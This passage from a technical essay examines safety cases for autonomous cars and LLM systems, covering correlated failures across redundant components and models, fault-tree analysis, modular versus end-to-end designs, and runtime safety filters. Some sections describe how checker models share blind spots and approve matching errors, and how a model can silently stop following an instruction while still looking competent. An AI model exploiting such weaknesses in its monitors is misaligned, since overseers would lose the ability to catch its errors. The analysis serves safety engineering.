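The simplest case in the paper has two events: a detector misses a vehicle, and the vehicle is in a dangerous position. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the detector misses dangerous vehicles no more often than vehicles in general. They reason that dangerous vehicles are close, which makes them easier to detect, and that a strange type of vehicle is more likely to be at the side of the road than directly ahead. Both reasons are sensible, but the paper gives no measurements to support them.

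There are also reasons to expect the opposite in the cases that lead to crashes. A car that detects a vehicle early slows down and keeps its distance, so the vehicles it misses will be overrepresented among those that end up dangerously close. Fog can both hide a vehicle and make drivers brake suddenly. Some things are dangerous because they are where nobody expects them, such as a truck on its side across the lane or the pedestrian in Tempe.

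This pair of events wouldn't have a tiny probability anyway, because there is often a vehicle directly ahead. To reach figures like 10⁻¹⁸, designers need several detectors that almost never fail together.

### Programs written separately

Engineers had already relied on a similar assumption in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the system takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They weren't allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. A program failed a test if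 it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on each of two tests.

Some pairs of programs never failed together, but others did so far more often than the total suggests. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and a program from California failed all of those too. The California program failed only 936 tests in all, so if the two had failed independently, they would have shared about 0.3 failures. In the notation of the 2016 paper, c for this pair is about 1,070, not 1.1.

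The students often made mistakes in the same places because those parts of the problem were hard. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision that the program had to use. Knight and Leveson found that about half the faults involved two or more programs.

The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them. Other teams' experiments have since confirmed the main result. Knight and Leveson conclude that a system with several versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, but they say it doesn't follow that having several versions is useless.

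### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Given the same specification, 48 of 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

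When Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But one bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and any two better programs could outvote it. The worst groups still failed 419 times. Voting thus removed the errors that only one program made but left most of the shared ones.

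Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured the lost benefit in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models, many of them small or fairly old, write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have produced. When all five programs came from the same model, that 44% fell to 24%. Using different prompts made almost no difference, which is a concern for systems that use several prompted copies of one model to check each other. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, and safety cases often concern rare conditions like these.

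Similar overlap appears when models answer questions instead of writing code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on a public leaderboard of 71 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when different companies had built them. The 60% figure measures how often wrong answers match, not how often both models are wrong, so it isn't an estimate of c. But matching errors matter when one model checks another, because a checker that would have made the same mistake is likely to approve it. The paper found that models used as judges overrated models weaker than themselves for this reason.

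A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but the models that were wrong tended to agree with each other. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) found signs that models from different providers also share high-confidence errors, though it compared them on only 46 questions.

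### Measuring the correlation

For two components with failure rates of 10⁻⁶, measuring c instead of assuming it takes almost three trillion examples, as many as counting the joint failures directly. An engineer would have to show that the second component fails in at most about 1.1 of every million cases in which the first fails. Showing this at 95% confidence requires nearly three million failures of the first component, which fails once in a million examples.

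Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), written at NASA, made the same argument as the 2016 paper. They considered three programs that run once a second and vote, each failing with probability 10⁻⁶ per run. The system fails when two programs fail together. If the programs fail independently, the probability of this is 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

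Testing can badly mislead engineers about whether programs fail independently. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but suppose the true rate is once in ten million. In 100 years of testing, the engineers would most likely see no joint failures. They might conclude that the programs were independent, when the system would actually fail about a thousand times as often as they thought. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can refute independence in fairly unreliable programs but can never confirm it in extremely reliable ones.

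The problem is smaller for components that fail more often. If two detectors each miss one vehicle in 1,000, a team can check whether their misses are independent with about 2.7 million labeled examples. Recorded driving can supply that many, and engineers can replay the recordings after each change, which is an advantage of testing modules. But to run this check, the team has to count how often both detectors miss the same vehicle, so it no longer needs to estimate that rate by multiplying the individual rates. Multiplying them saves testing only if the team has other evidence that the misses are independent.

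### Different sensors, different designs and contracts

Physics is the best alternative source of support for a small c. Radar doesn't need light, so it can keep working when darkness disables a camera. Butler and Finelli accept independence for physical hardware faults when the components are electrically isolated and have separate housings and power supplies. They reject it for design errors, which come from human reasoning. Using different sensors therefore supports a small c for the hardware and for some kinds of bad visibility. It gives less support for detection software trained on the same labels, and none for errors in a planner that receives the combined result. The Tempe car had detected the woman, so another sensor might not have helped.

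Redundancy can still make a system safer when failures are correlated and c is well above 1. With c = 1,000, roughly the value for the Virginia and California programs, three components at 10⁻⁶ would have a joint failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹, a thousand times better than one component alone. This justifies building the redundant parts, but it doesn't justify putting 10⁻⁹ in a safety case, because the engineers have no evidence that c is 1,000 rather than 100,000.

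Designers can also pursue diversity deliberately. Nogueira and colleagues found that some pairs of models overlapped much less than others, so a developer could measure the overlap and choose a complementary pair. Another approach uses a second version only to detect disagreement. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 control system that disconnected when its two programs disagreed, and Swedish railway software that turned the signals red when its programs did. Both systems had a safe response available, which a car in fast traffic may not have. Neither system could detect an error that both of its programs made in the same way.

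Engineers can use contracts between components to try to deduce the safety of the whole system instead of estimating it statistically. A contract states what a component guarantees and what it assumes about its inputs. Perception might guarantee to report every vehicle within 80 meters, with its position accurate to half a meter. The planner might guarantee that the car can always stop before it reaches any reported vehicle, assuming the report is that accurate. If both guarantees hold, the car won't run into a vehicle ahead of it, and engineers don't have to estimate how the components' failures are correlated.

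Engineers may be able to prove that a planner made of explicit rules meets the guarantee in its contract. But they can't currently prove that a neural network reports every vehicle, so they must again rely on statistical evidence for perception. A contract also requires an interface whose contents have a meaning, so nobody can write one for a hidden vector, although engineers can write one for the final trajectory of an end-to-end network.

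### Failures when every module works

The product covers only one kind of failure at a time. For the whole car, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add up the kinds. If g_j means that submodule j fails, and all the submodules work at least half the time, then

P[system fails] ≤ 2 Σ_j P[g_j] + P[system fails | no submodule fails].

They compare the last term, the residual, to a sudden tire explosion and assume it is close to zero. This is the weakest step in the paper, because the residual includes every crash in which each module did what its tests required but the combination was dangerous. Measuring it requires running the whole system and counting failures in trials where all the modules work, which is nearly every trial, so the full 1/ε testing requirement still applies.

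The Tempe crash is an example. Even if the unstable labels count as a perception failure, Uber would have needed a test for label stability before the crash to include them in the sum of component failures. Its engineers had little reason to write one unless they knew how the prediction software reacted to a change of label.

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the paper on the 1986 experiment, has based her later work on the argument that safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, including the people who operate it, and that reliable components can interact to cause an accident. In Tempe, the one-second braking delay might have been tolerable with an attentive operator, so testing the braking software alone could not have settled whether the delay was safe. Her method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts from the accidents to prevent. Analysts identify when taking,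 omitting or mistiming each control action, such as braking, would be dangerous, and then look for ways this could happen even if no component fails.

Component tests are still useful if Leveson's argument is right. If a detector misses one cyclist in ten, its designers know the car is unsafe without driving it. Tests of parts are good at showing that a system is not ready, but they can support a claim about the whole only when someone has also analyzed how the parts interact. STPA helps find those interactions, but it doesn't produce a failure rate.

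Eight years after their paper, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua no longer rested the case on failure rates alone. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024), they kept a long average time between failures as a necessary condition and added a requirement to eliminate unreasonable risk, with the company open about which risks it considers unreasonable.

### Fault trees for a network without parts

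Safety engineers have two standard ways to organize this kind of reasoning. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they work upward from the parts. They list how each part can fail and what would follow, then score each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, which they use to decide what to fix first. In fault tree analysis, they work downward from an accident to its causes. An OR gate means any one of several causes is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur. If the causes are independent, analysts multiply their probabilities at an AND gate. The 2016 bound is an AND gate calculation that allows for some dependence.

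An end-to-end network would appear in a fault tree as a single box. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from NVIDIA, adapts fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) by dividing the network into blocks, such as the encoder that compresses the camera images, the stage that cleans up the compressed representation, and the trajectory planner. This requires access to the network's architecture. The proposal then matches failures typical of AI to standard FMEA terms. For example, it classifies a hallucinated pedestrian as an "incorrect value" and training data too old to include e-scooters as a "missing value".

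For instance, compressing the network's numbers to save memory might make it perceive obstacles that don't exist. Pitale and colleagues scored this 9 for severity, 7 for frequency and 4 for difficulty of detection, for a product of 252. They then added a monitor that estimates the network's uncertainty and lowered the detection score to 1, which reduced the product to 63.

All eight risks in their analysis improve this way. The severity and frequency scores stay the same, while expert judgment lowers the detection score to 1, without an experiment showing that the monitors catch the errors. A score of 1 assumes almost perfect detection. If the monitor were only good enough for a 3, the phantom obstacles would still score 189.

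HySAFE-AI is a useful checklist because it makes engineers consider outdated data and compressed weights, which a conventional analysis might leave out. But the blocks are still hard to test separately, because they pass each other hidden vectors that have no specified correct value.

The revised design also adds a safety evaluator that rejects physically dangerous trajectories and an arbitrator that selects among the plans that pass. Pitale and colleagues say that these turn single points of failure into failures that need two or more causes. This replaces an OR gate in the fault tree with an AND gate, so the benefit again depends on whether the causes are independent. A physics check can reject a 90-degree turn at highway speed without the network. But if it takes its list of obstacles from the network, it will miss the obstacles the network misses, as the final correction in UniAD does.

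### Four designs for a driverless highway car

*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes common-cause failure in its comparison of four designs for a Level 4 highway car, which drives without human supervision under defined conditions. In the paper's mathematical model, components fail at random and nobody repairs them, so every car eventually ends up either safely stopped or in an unsafe state.

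| Design | Arrangement | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Triple modular redundancy | Three complete driving channels and a vote | Runs longest if the channels seldom disagree; least safe if they often do |
| Channel-wise doer/checker/fallback | A main channel and a fallback, with one monitor for both | Second safest over 35,000 hours, but stops early |
| Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback | A main channel and a fallback, each with its own checker | Safest over 35,000 hours, but more likely than the channel-wise design to end unsafely in the long run |
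| AD-EYE | A main channel kept within limits by a supervisor, and an unchecked fallback | Most likely to end in a safe stop in the long run |

Designs that keep driving after a failure run longer, but they risk a second failure. In triple modular redundancy, two faulty channels can issue the same dangerous command and outvote the good one.

Drago and colleagues assumed that each complex component fails once in 100,000 hours and that common-cause failures make up 12.5% of the total. Varying the common-cause share between 5% and 20% changed neither the order of the designs by average time to failure nor the long-run split between safe and unsafe endings. A larger share made every design last longer on average, because the model holds each component's total failure rate fixed. One shared event therefore replaces several separate ones, and the car has fewer failures overall.

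The ranking is the same for any share within that range, but these results don't show that the range is right. The figures are preliminary estimates agreed with an industry working group, and Drago and colleagues haven't compared the model with real vehicles. The model also assumes that failures occur at a constant rate, whereas a design error stays hidden until a particular situation occurs and can then affect every channel with the same blind spot.

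The model also gives all four designs the same common-cause share, so it can't test whether a simpler fallback would have fewer failures in common with the main channel than a third full channel would. The hope that it would is one reason to build the simpler fallback.

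## What fixed interfaces cost: lost information and compounding errors

The designers of a modular pipeline decide in advance what information each module can pass on. Any information they leave out never reaches the later modules, and a mistake in an early module can spoil the work of every module after it. Both problems can cause crashes, and together they are the best argument that combining the modules could improve safety.

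### What an interface leaves out

Suppose a car approaches two pedestrians standing at the curb. One has looked at the car, and the other is looking at a phone. The object list gives each a position, a speed of zero and the label "pedestrian", so the planner receives two nearly identical entries. Suppose also that 1% of pedestrians who have looked step out, that 19% of those who haven't looked do, and that the two groups are equally common. The planner then has to treat every pedestrian as a 10% risk, so it will brake too much for those who have looked and too little for those who haven't. A network that receives the camera images could learn the difference even if no engineer had thought about glances.

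Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a general form of this argument. They wrote it for teams of language models, but it applies to any interface. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything available before the interface, and M the message that crosses it. Since M is computed from C alone, the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, gives

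I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The lowest error rate that anyone could achieve with C is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable with M. The proof is short. Anyone who has C can generate M from it and then do whatever the next module would have done, so having C can't be a disadvantage.

The theorem compares the best possible uses of C and M, but real networks fall short of these. A network may never learn what a glance means, or may miss one in a busy street. The object list also removes irrelevant details, such as the color of a pedestrian's coat, so the planner can't learn false rules about them.

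Tran and Kiela gave a single model and several systems that divided the work the same budget of reasoning tokens (words or parts of words) for questions that required combining several facts. The single model was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. The margins could be slight. With 500 tokens, the single model averaged 39.0%, while a chain of workers that passed their results along averaged 37.6%.

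Designers can add fields to an interface, such as whether a pedestrian has looked at the car. But they must first think of each field, and then they need labeled examples and a planner that uses it. Passing hidden vectors between modules as well, as UniAD does, preserves information that no one thought to specify, but it makes the system harder to audit.

### Speech with and without a transcript

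Designers of voice assistants face the same choice. In a transcript-based assistant, one module transcribes the caller's speech, a language model writes a reply, and another module reads the reply aloud. A speech-to-speech assistant is a single model that takes in audio and produces audio.

A transcript loses tone, hesitation and background sounds. Someone who phones a health line and says "I'm fine, just tired" in slurred speech may be having a stroke, but the transcript could be identical to that of a healthy caller. Recognition errors are also hard to undo. If the first module outputs "thirty seats" when the caller said "thirteen", the language model has no audio to check and can only prompt the caller to confirm the number.

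However, a transcript lets software block a forbidden sentence before the caller hears it, and gives the company a log of the exact words that the language model received. A company can run a separate speech recognizer alongside a speech-to-speech model, but this is a weaker safeguard. The software has to hold back the audio until the check is finished, or the caller may hear half of the forbidden sentence. The recognizer could also transcribe "thirteen" as "thirty" even if the model processed it correctly. And a text filter can't detect a mocking tone in a reply whose words are harmless.

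For train bookings, the transcript is probably the better choice, because the bot can read the details back and the caller's tone rarely matters. On a health line, the information missing from a transcript matters more. The line could keep the transcript and add a detector that transfers callers with slurred speech to a nurse, though this would recover only the one signal its designers had specified.

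### Multiplying the error rates

If a pipeline has four stages and each is right 95% of the time, the usual calculation gives

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81,

so the whole system fails almost one time in five. The calculation assumes that every error is fatal, that no later stage repairs it, and that the stages fail independently.

A pipeline succeeds more often when its stages fail on the same inputs, although such overlap undermines redundant detectors. If all four stages fail on the same 5% of inputs, such as foggy nights, the system succeeds 95% of the time. If each stage fails on a different 5%, the system succeeds 80% of the time, so the 81% for independent failures is close to the worst case.

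Many errors are also harmless or repairable. A planner that leaves a wide margin can tolerate a small error in a cyclist's position. For errors that do matter, Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model a checker that catches a share q of them and orders a retry. If a stage fails with probability e and a retry fails with probability e_r, the stage's failure rate drops to

e × (1 − q(1 − e_r)).

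If both failure rates are 5% and the checker catches 80% of errors, each stage fails 1.2% of the time and all four stages succeed 95% of the time. If the checker catches only 40% of errors because it shares many of the stage's blind spots, all four stages succeed 88% of the time.

Multiplying the stages' accuracies can also overestimate the pipeline's accuracy, because engineers often test each stage on perfect inputs. A prediction module that is right 95% of the time with hand-labeled positions may do worse with positions from the perception module, even when those positions pass the perception module's tests.

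A fused network still has to detect the cyclist, anticipate his path and steer around him, and it can get any of these wrong, so the 81% figure doesn't show that it would do better. Its advantage is that it doesn't have to choose a single answer at each stage. If the images suggest a 60% chance of a bicycle and a 40% chance of a pedestrian, a strict object list may contain only "bicycle", while a hidden vector can preserve both probabilities. A modular interface can preserve them too, if the designers include them and the next module uses them.

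### The cost of keeping everything

Keeping all the information in one place has its own cost. Language models often become less reliable as their input grows, so dividing a long job among fresh copies of a model can help even though each handoff loses something. Anchan and Sen compare the two costs. Suppose each step adds k tokens to a single model's input, each extra token raises the loss per step by λ, and each handoff costs h and adds a summary of s tokens. (They measure loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate, so an h of 0.02 is roughly a 2% chance of failure.) Giving every step to a fresh copy then wins when the number of steps L satisfies

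L > 2(h + λs) / (λk).

In their illustration, k is 400, s is 300, h is 0.02 and λ is 0.000005. The threshold is 21.5 steps, so dividing the job is worthwhile from 22 steps onward. If λ is zero, meaning that long inputs do no harm, dividing the job is never worthwhile, as Tran and Kiela's theorem implies.

Anchan and Sen tested the model on a bookkeeping task with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open language model. They measured the two effects separately and predicted that a system divided into copies handling five steps each would start to outperform an undivided one at a depth of 10 steps. The divided system did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They ran no test short enough to check the predicted crossover.

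In a smaller experiment that bears directly on controllability, Anchan and Sen gave the same model arithmetic problems after varying amounts of irrelevant text, with an instruction at the top to end with a line in a set format. With hardly any extra text, the model got the arithmetic wrong 5.5% of the time and never left out the required line. With about 63,000 tokens of input, it got the arithmetic wrong 6.0% of the time and left out the line 25.5% of the time. In 47 of those 51 omissions, the number was right. A model can therefore stop following a rule given at the start of a very long conversation while its answers still look competent.

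The way a job is divided also affects performance. Anchan and Sen cite an audit that tested GPT-5 on investors' transactions embedded in long price tables. When experts divided the work by investor and used ordinary code to coordinate it, the score rose from 57.0 to 96.5. Frameworks that automatically designed the division gained at most 6.6 points. The experts' design raised the score of GPT-4o, an older model, only from 22.1 to 22.6, probably because it couldn't do the individual pieces reliably.

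### Parts tuned for their own targets

Teams that build modules separately also tune them separately, but a better score for one module doesn't always make the car safer. Suppose one detector misplaces a parked car across the road by 10 centimeters and the cyclist ahead by 60, for an average error of 35. Another misplaces the parked car by 60 centimeters and the cyclist by 20, for an average of 40. A team that ranks detectors by average error will choose the first, although the second is better for planning because the cyclist's position matters more. Nushi and colleagues found a similar problem in a captioning system, where a more accurate list of words sometimes led to a worse caption.

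Training the parts together addresses this. If an error in the cyclist's position spoils the planned path, the training signal pushes the detector to reduce that error. An error in the parked car's position produces little such pressure. Developers of separate modules can imitate this by giving more weight to objects in the vehicle's path, but they have to work out which errors matter themselves.

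Joint training optimizes only for the goal that engineers can write down, though, and in driving that goal is often similarity to a human driver. By that measure, a full stop would have counted as the error where Teslas made rolling stops.

### Mobileye's case for built-in structure

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, whose company Mobileye sells engineered driving systems, accept that an interface loses information but argue that the loss is worth it. They divide a learned system's error into bias (approximation error) and variance (generalization error). Bias arises when the design can't represent everything that matters, as when the object list has no field for glances. Variance arises when the system fits its training examples but fails on new ones. A fixed object list adds bias but reduces variance by keeping the system from learning many false patterns. An end-to-end network avoids this bias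 but needs much more data to reduce its variance.

They add that a network has to fit on the car's computer, which also introduces some bias, and that an engineered car can include an extra subsystem that bypasses the object list. They cite Waymo as proof that an engineered system's bias can be small enough for a safe driverless car, although Waymo has since moved to fewer, larger models.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz give an example of how hard it might be to reduce variance with data alone. Mobileye's target is one critical failure in 10⁷ hours of driving. They estimated from public data that Tesla's system drove about 10 hours between critical failures in 2024, but they suppose that an end-to-end car has reached 10⁶ hours. They also suppose that all its remaining failures come from 1,000 rare cases, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, so engineers have to eliminate 900 of them to reach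 the target. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day would encounter one failure a day. They conclude that the work would take around three years, even if every fix succeeded and caused no new failures.

On their own assumptions it would take longer, because failures become rarer as engineers fix them. With 500 cases left, one appears every two days, and with 100 left, one appears every ten days. The expected time is

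1,000 × (1/1,000 + 1/999 + … + 1/101) ≈ 2,300 days,

or about 6.3 years. Ten times as much driving would cut this to under eight months, and engineers could also search for rare cases in simulation.

The example shows why the last improvements are slow, but it isn't really an argument against end-to-end systems, because an engineered car with the same 1,000 rare cases would need just as long. To favor the engineered car, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz would have to show that it has fewer such cases, as their 2016 bound on joint failures tried to do, or that one repair can remove many of them. The second is plausible, since a rule to stop for any solid object in the lane covers mattresses, ladders and fallen trees at once, if perception detects them. But a large network may also generalize from a mattress to a ladder, and nobody knows how often either approach succeeds with cases this rare. Shashua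 and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge that the real distribution could be better or worse than their example.

They argue more convincingly that an end-to-end network can learn from an object list without relying on it to drive. A rare vehicle such as a tractor appears at the side of the road far more often than directly ahead. A network that learns only from steering and braking learns little from the roadside tractor, because the driver doesn't react to it. If the network is also trained to output a list of vehicles, it learns to detect tractors before one blocks its lane. This keeps much of the benefit of named categories without restricting the planner to them.

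But this approach moves many of the designers' decisions into the training data. Mobileye generates its labels automatically with software that works out the objects' actual positions, so engineers still write code that determines which objects to include, how to measure their positions and which recordings to discard. If that code mislabeled people on crutches, the network would learn the mistake, which would not appear in the driving software's code.

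Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also see no reason to train a network to do what engineers can calculate directly. ChatGPT multiplies large numbers by writing a short program, and a car can likewise compute its stopping distance from its speed and braking force. Training a network to do that calculation preserves no additional information and introduces another source of error.

### How many examples learning requires

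*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) makes part of the variance argument precise. In its setup, an unknown rule reads a string of symbols and adds one more. The system applies the rule T times, and the last symbol is its answer. A learner with end-to-end supervision sees only the starting string and the answer, while one with step-by-step supervision also sees every symbol in between.

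The number of examples needed depends on how varied the possible rules are, which theorists measure by the VC dimension d. This is the largest number of inputs for which the rules can produce every combination of yes-or-no answers. To reach an error rate of ε, leaving aside smaller terms, a learner needs:

| Supervision | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | At most about T × d / ε |
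| Every step, 2025 result | At most about d × log T / ε |
| Every step, 2026 result | At most about c / ε, where c doesn't depend on T |

The 2026 result comes from *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026). Intuitively, the difference arises because a worked solution with 1,000 visible steps contains 1,000 examples of the rule in use, while a learner that sees only the answer gets one result that depends on all 1,000 steps. Joshi and colleagues constructed sets of rules for which end-to-end learning needs a number of examples proportional to T. Hanneke and colleagues proved that, for other sets, the number can grow at almost any rate between constant and linear.

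These theorems suit a language model that writes out its reasoning, because the same network produces every step. They apply much less to a car, where perception, prediction and planning are different functions. Joshi and colleagues point out that when each step has its own function, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to T even if every step is supervised. A car also has only a few stages, so linear growth might be manageable.

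Counting examples also leaves out how many labels each one needs, and a fully supervised example needs T labels, one per step. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner can avoid most of this labeling by choosing which steps to ask about. The learner starts with short stretches and then combines them, and the number of labels grows more slowly than any power of T. The proof requires each step to depend only on the current state and the next input.

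Supervising the steps doesn't always help, and Hanneke and colleagues give an extreme counterexample. Each of an unlimited number of prompts has its own hidden bit, set arbitrarily to 0 or 1. The system alternates between outputting that bit and outputting 0, starting with the bit. After an even number of steps the answer is always 0, so an end-to-end learner needs no examples. But no learner can learn the first step, because knowing the bits for some prompts doesn't help predict the bits for others. After an odd number of steps the answer is the hidden bit, and no amount of supervision makes it learnable. The theorem in the table doesn't cover this case, because the set of rules has an infinite VC dimension.

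A car that has to steer around an object doesn't need to know whether it is a mattress or a sofa, but a perception module may have to choose a label, and later modules may depend on it. This dependence caused problems in the Tempe crash, where the label for the woman kept changing. An end-to-end network wouldn't have had to label her, although it could have failed to brake for other reasons.

### One booking bot, three designs

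The most direct comparison for chatbots is Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025), in *clem: todd*. They tested bots on 117 tasks that involved booking restaurants, hotels and trains, with a language model playing the customer. One design used a single model that could call tools. Another was a fixed pipeline in which a program ran separate language-model modules in a set order. In a third, a language model acted as the dialogue manager and decided which module to run next. These are the shares of tasks that ended in a correct booking:

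| Model | Single model | Fixed pipeline | Modules run by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 65% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71% | 41% | 68% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69% | 43% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9% | 26% | 24% |

The fixed pipeline was clearly worse for the three larger models. GPT-4o's lead with a language-model manager is only three or four bookings, which could easily be chance. The smallest model in the table did better when the job was divided, perhaps because it could handle each part but not the whole job at once.

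Chalamalasetti and colleagues attribute part of the damage to lost information, because the modules worked without the full conversation. A customer's earlier request for a cheap hotel could be missing when a later module needed it. Formatting errors also contributed, because the test ended a conversation as soon as a model produced a badly formatted message, and a pipeline makes more calls per turn, so it has more chances to produce one. Smaller tasks helped GPT-4o to get the format right, however. Most of its failures as a single model were train bookings with a time limit, where it often got the format wrong.

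The pipeline was also deliberately simple, and Chalamalasetti and colleagues accept that its design may explain some of the low scores. Giving every module the whole conversation would probably fix many of the failed bookings, but the booking form would no longer limit what information the modules use.

Nobody appears to have repeated this three-way comparison with newer models, but related tests suggest that the choice now affects success rates less. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a planner and executor on 729 office-software tasks. Dividing the work helped weaker models modestly, but with Claude Opus 4.6 the two designs had nearly equal success rates, 78.7% and 78.8%. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), one model playing every role in a single conversation matched or slightly beat separate agents, partly because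 each role could use the full context.

Some of the reported advantages of divided systems also come from extra computation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies, mostly of agents that debate each other. The team of agents beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but lost its lead in 53 of them when the single model could also sample several answers.

Some evidence still supports separating decision-making from writing replies. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) found that models were worse at solving travel problems during a booking conversation than in isolation, partly because the same model had to both call tools and write replies.

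Airbnb separated planning from writing in its customer-service assistant, which handles millions of conversations a month. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company replaced one large model with a planner of similar size and a smaller model that writes the reply. The planner selects actions by their identifiers, and ordinary software blocks any action the planner didn't select. On about 1,000 replayed turns, the share of replies that offered a nonexistent action fell from 2.14% to zero. When the assistant displayed a reservation, it was the right one 89.1% of the time, up from 8.3%, but the assistant found only 67.3% of the reservations it should have displayed, down from 75.2%.

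The new interface also caused errors. Mistakes in attributing facts to the customer's own data rose from 0.12% to 6.19%. Some were only incomplete citations, but in others the writer filled a gap with a value that the planner hadn't passed on. The writer's smaller size and new prompts may also have contributed. In an early version, the planner passed on only the passages that the reply would cite. This shortened the handoff, but the writer had no information about why an action was unavailable. Airbnb therefore added the planner's earlier decisions and tool results to the interface.

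## Independent safety checks around learned robot controllers

A runtime safety filter avoids many of the drawbacks of fixed interfaces because it leaves the learned network intact and checks only its output actions. The network can use everything in its camera images, and a separate component can still slow or stop the robot. Developers use similar checkers on the trajectories that driving networks produce, but robot arms are easier to experiment on, and researchers have measured how much several kinds of filter help and where they fail.

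### A simple controller in reserve

An older design, Simplex, pairs a complex controller that engineers can't fully verify with a simple one that they can. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting task. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove the same of a fast one. They run the fast program first and let it rearrange the items, but not add, delete or change any. They then run a short check that the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the items. The result is correct whatever the fast program does.

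A robot's command is harder to check than a sorted list because often no one can establish that the command is right. Simplex instead checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system stable after the command. If it might not, a decision module rejects the command and gives control to the simple controller. Otherwise the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight-control software was new and complex. Its backup used control laws developed for the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the plane within the conditions that the backup can handle.

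Engineers have to verify that faults in the complex software of such a system cannot corrupt the simple controller or the software around it, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works despite every fault they have assumed is possible. None of this requires them to analyze the complex controller, so the design suits neural networks well.

The original design has two drawbacks for a robot. First, engineers have to trust both the simple controller and the decision module, although Mehmood (2021) describes a variant that guarantees safety even with an unverified backup controller. In that variant, the backup supplies sequences of future commands, and the decision module stores one such sequence to fall back on. Second, the simple controller never gives control back, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, which adapts the design to neural controllers.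 A household robot built to the original design would therefore abandon its job after one false alarm.

### A speed limit near a person's hand

Simplex accepts a command or replaces the controller. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction, in which the filter changes the learned controller's command only as much as safety requires. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the method. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. The filter permits an action u only if

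ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ḣ is the rate at which h would change, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the safe region h is zero, so no permitted action can lower it further. Elsewhere an action can lower h, but only slowly when the robot is near the edge. Some earlier versions of the condition didn't let h fall at all, which would prevent a robot from approaching a person even from across a room. Among the permitted actions, the filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's request.

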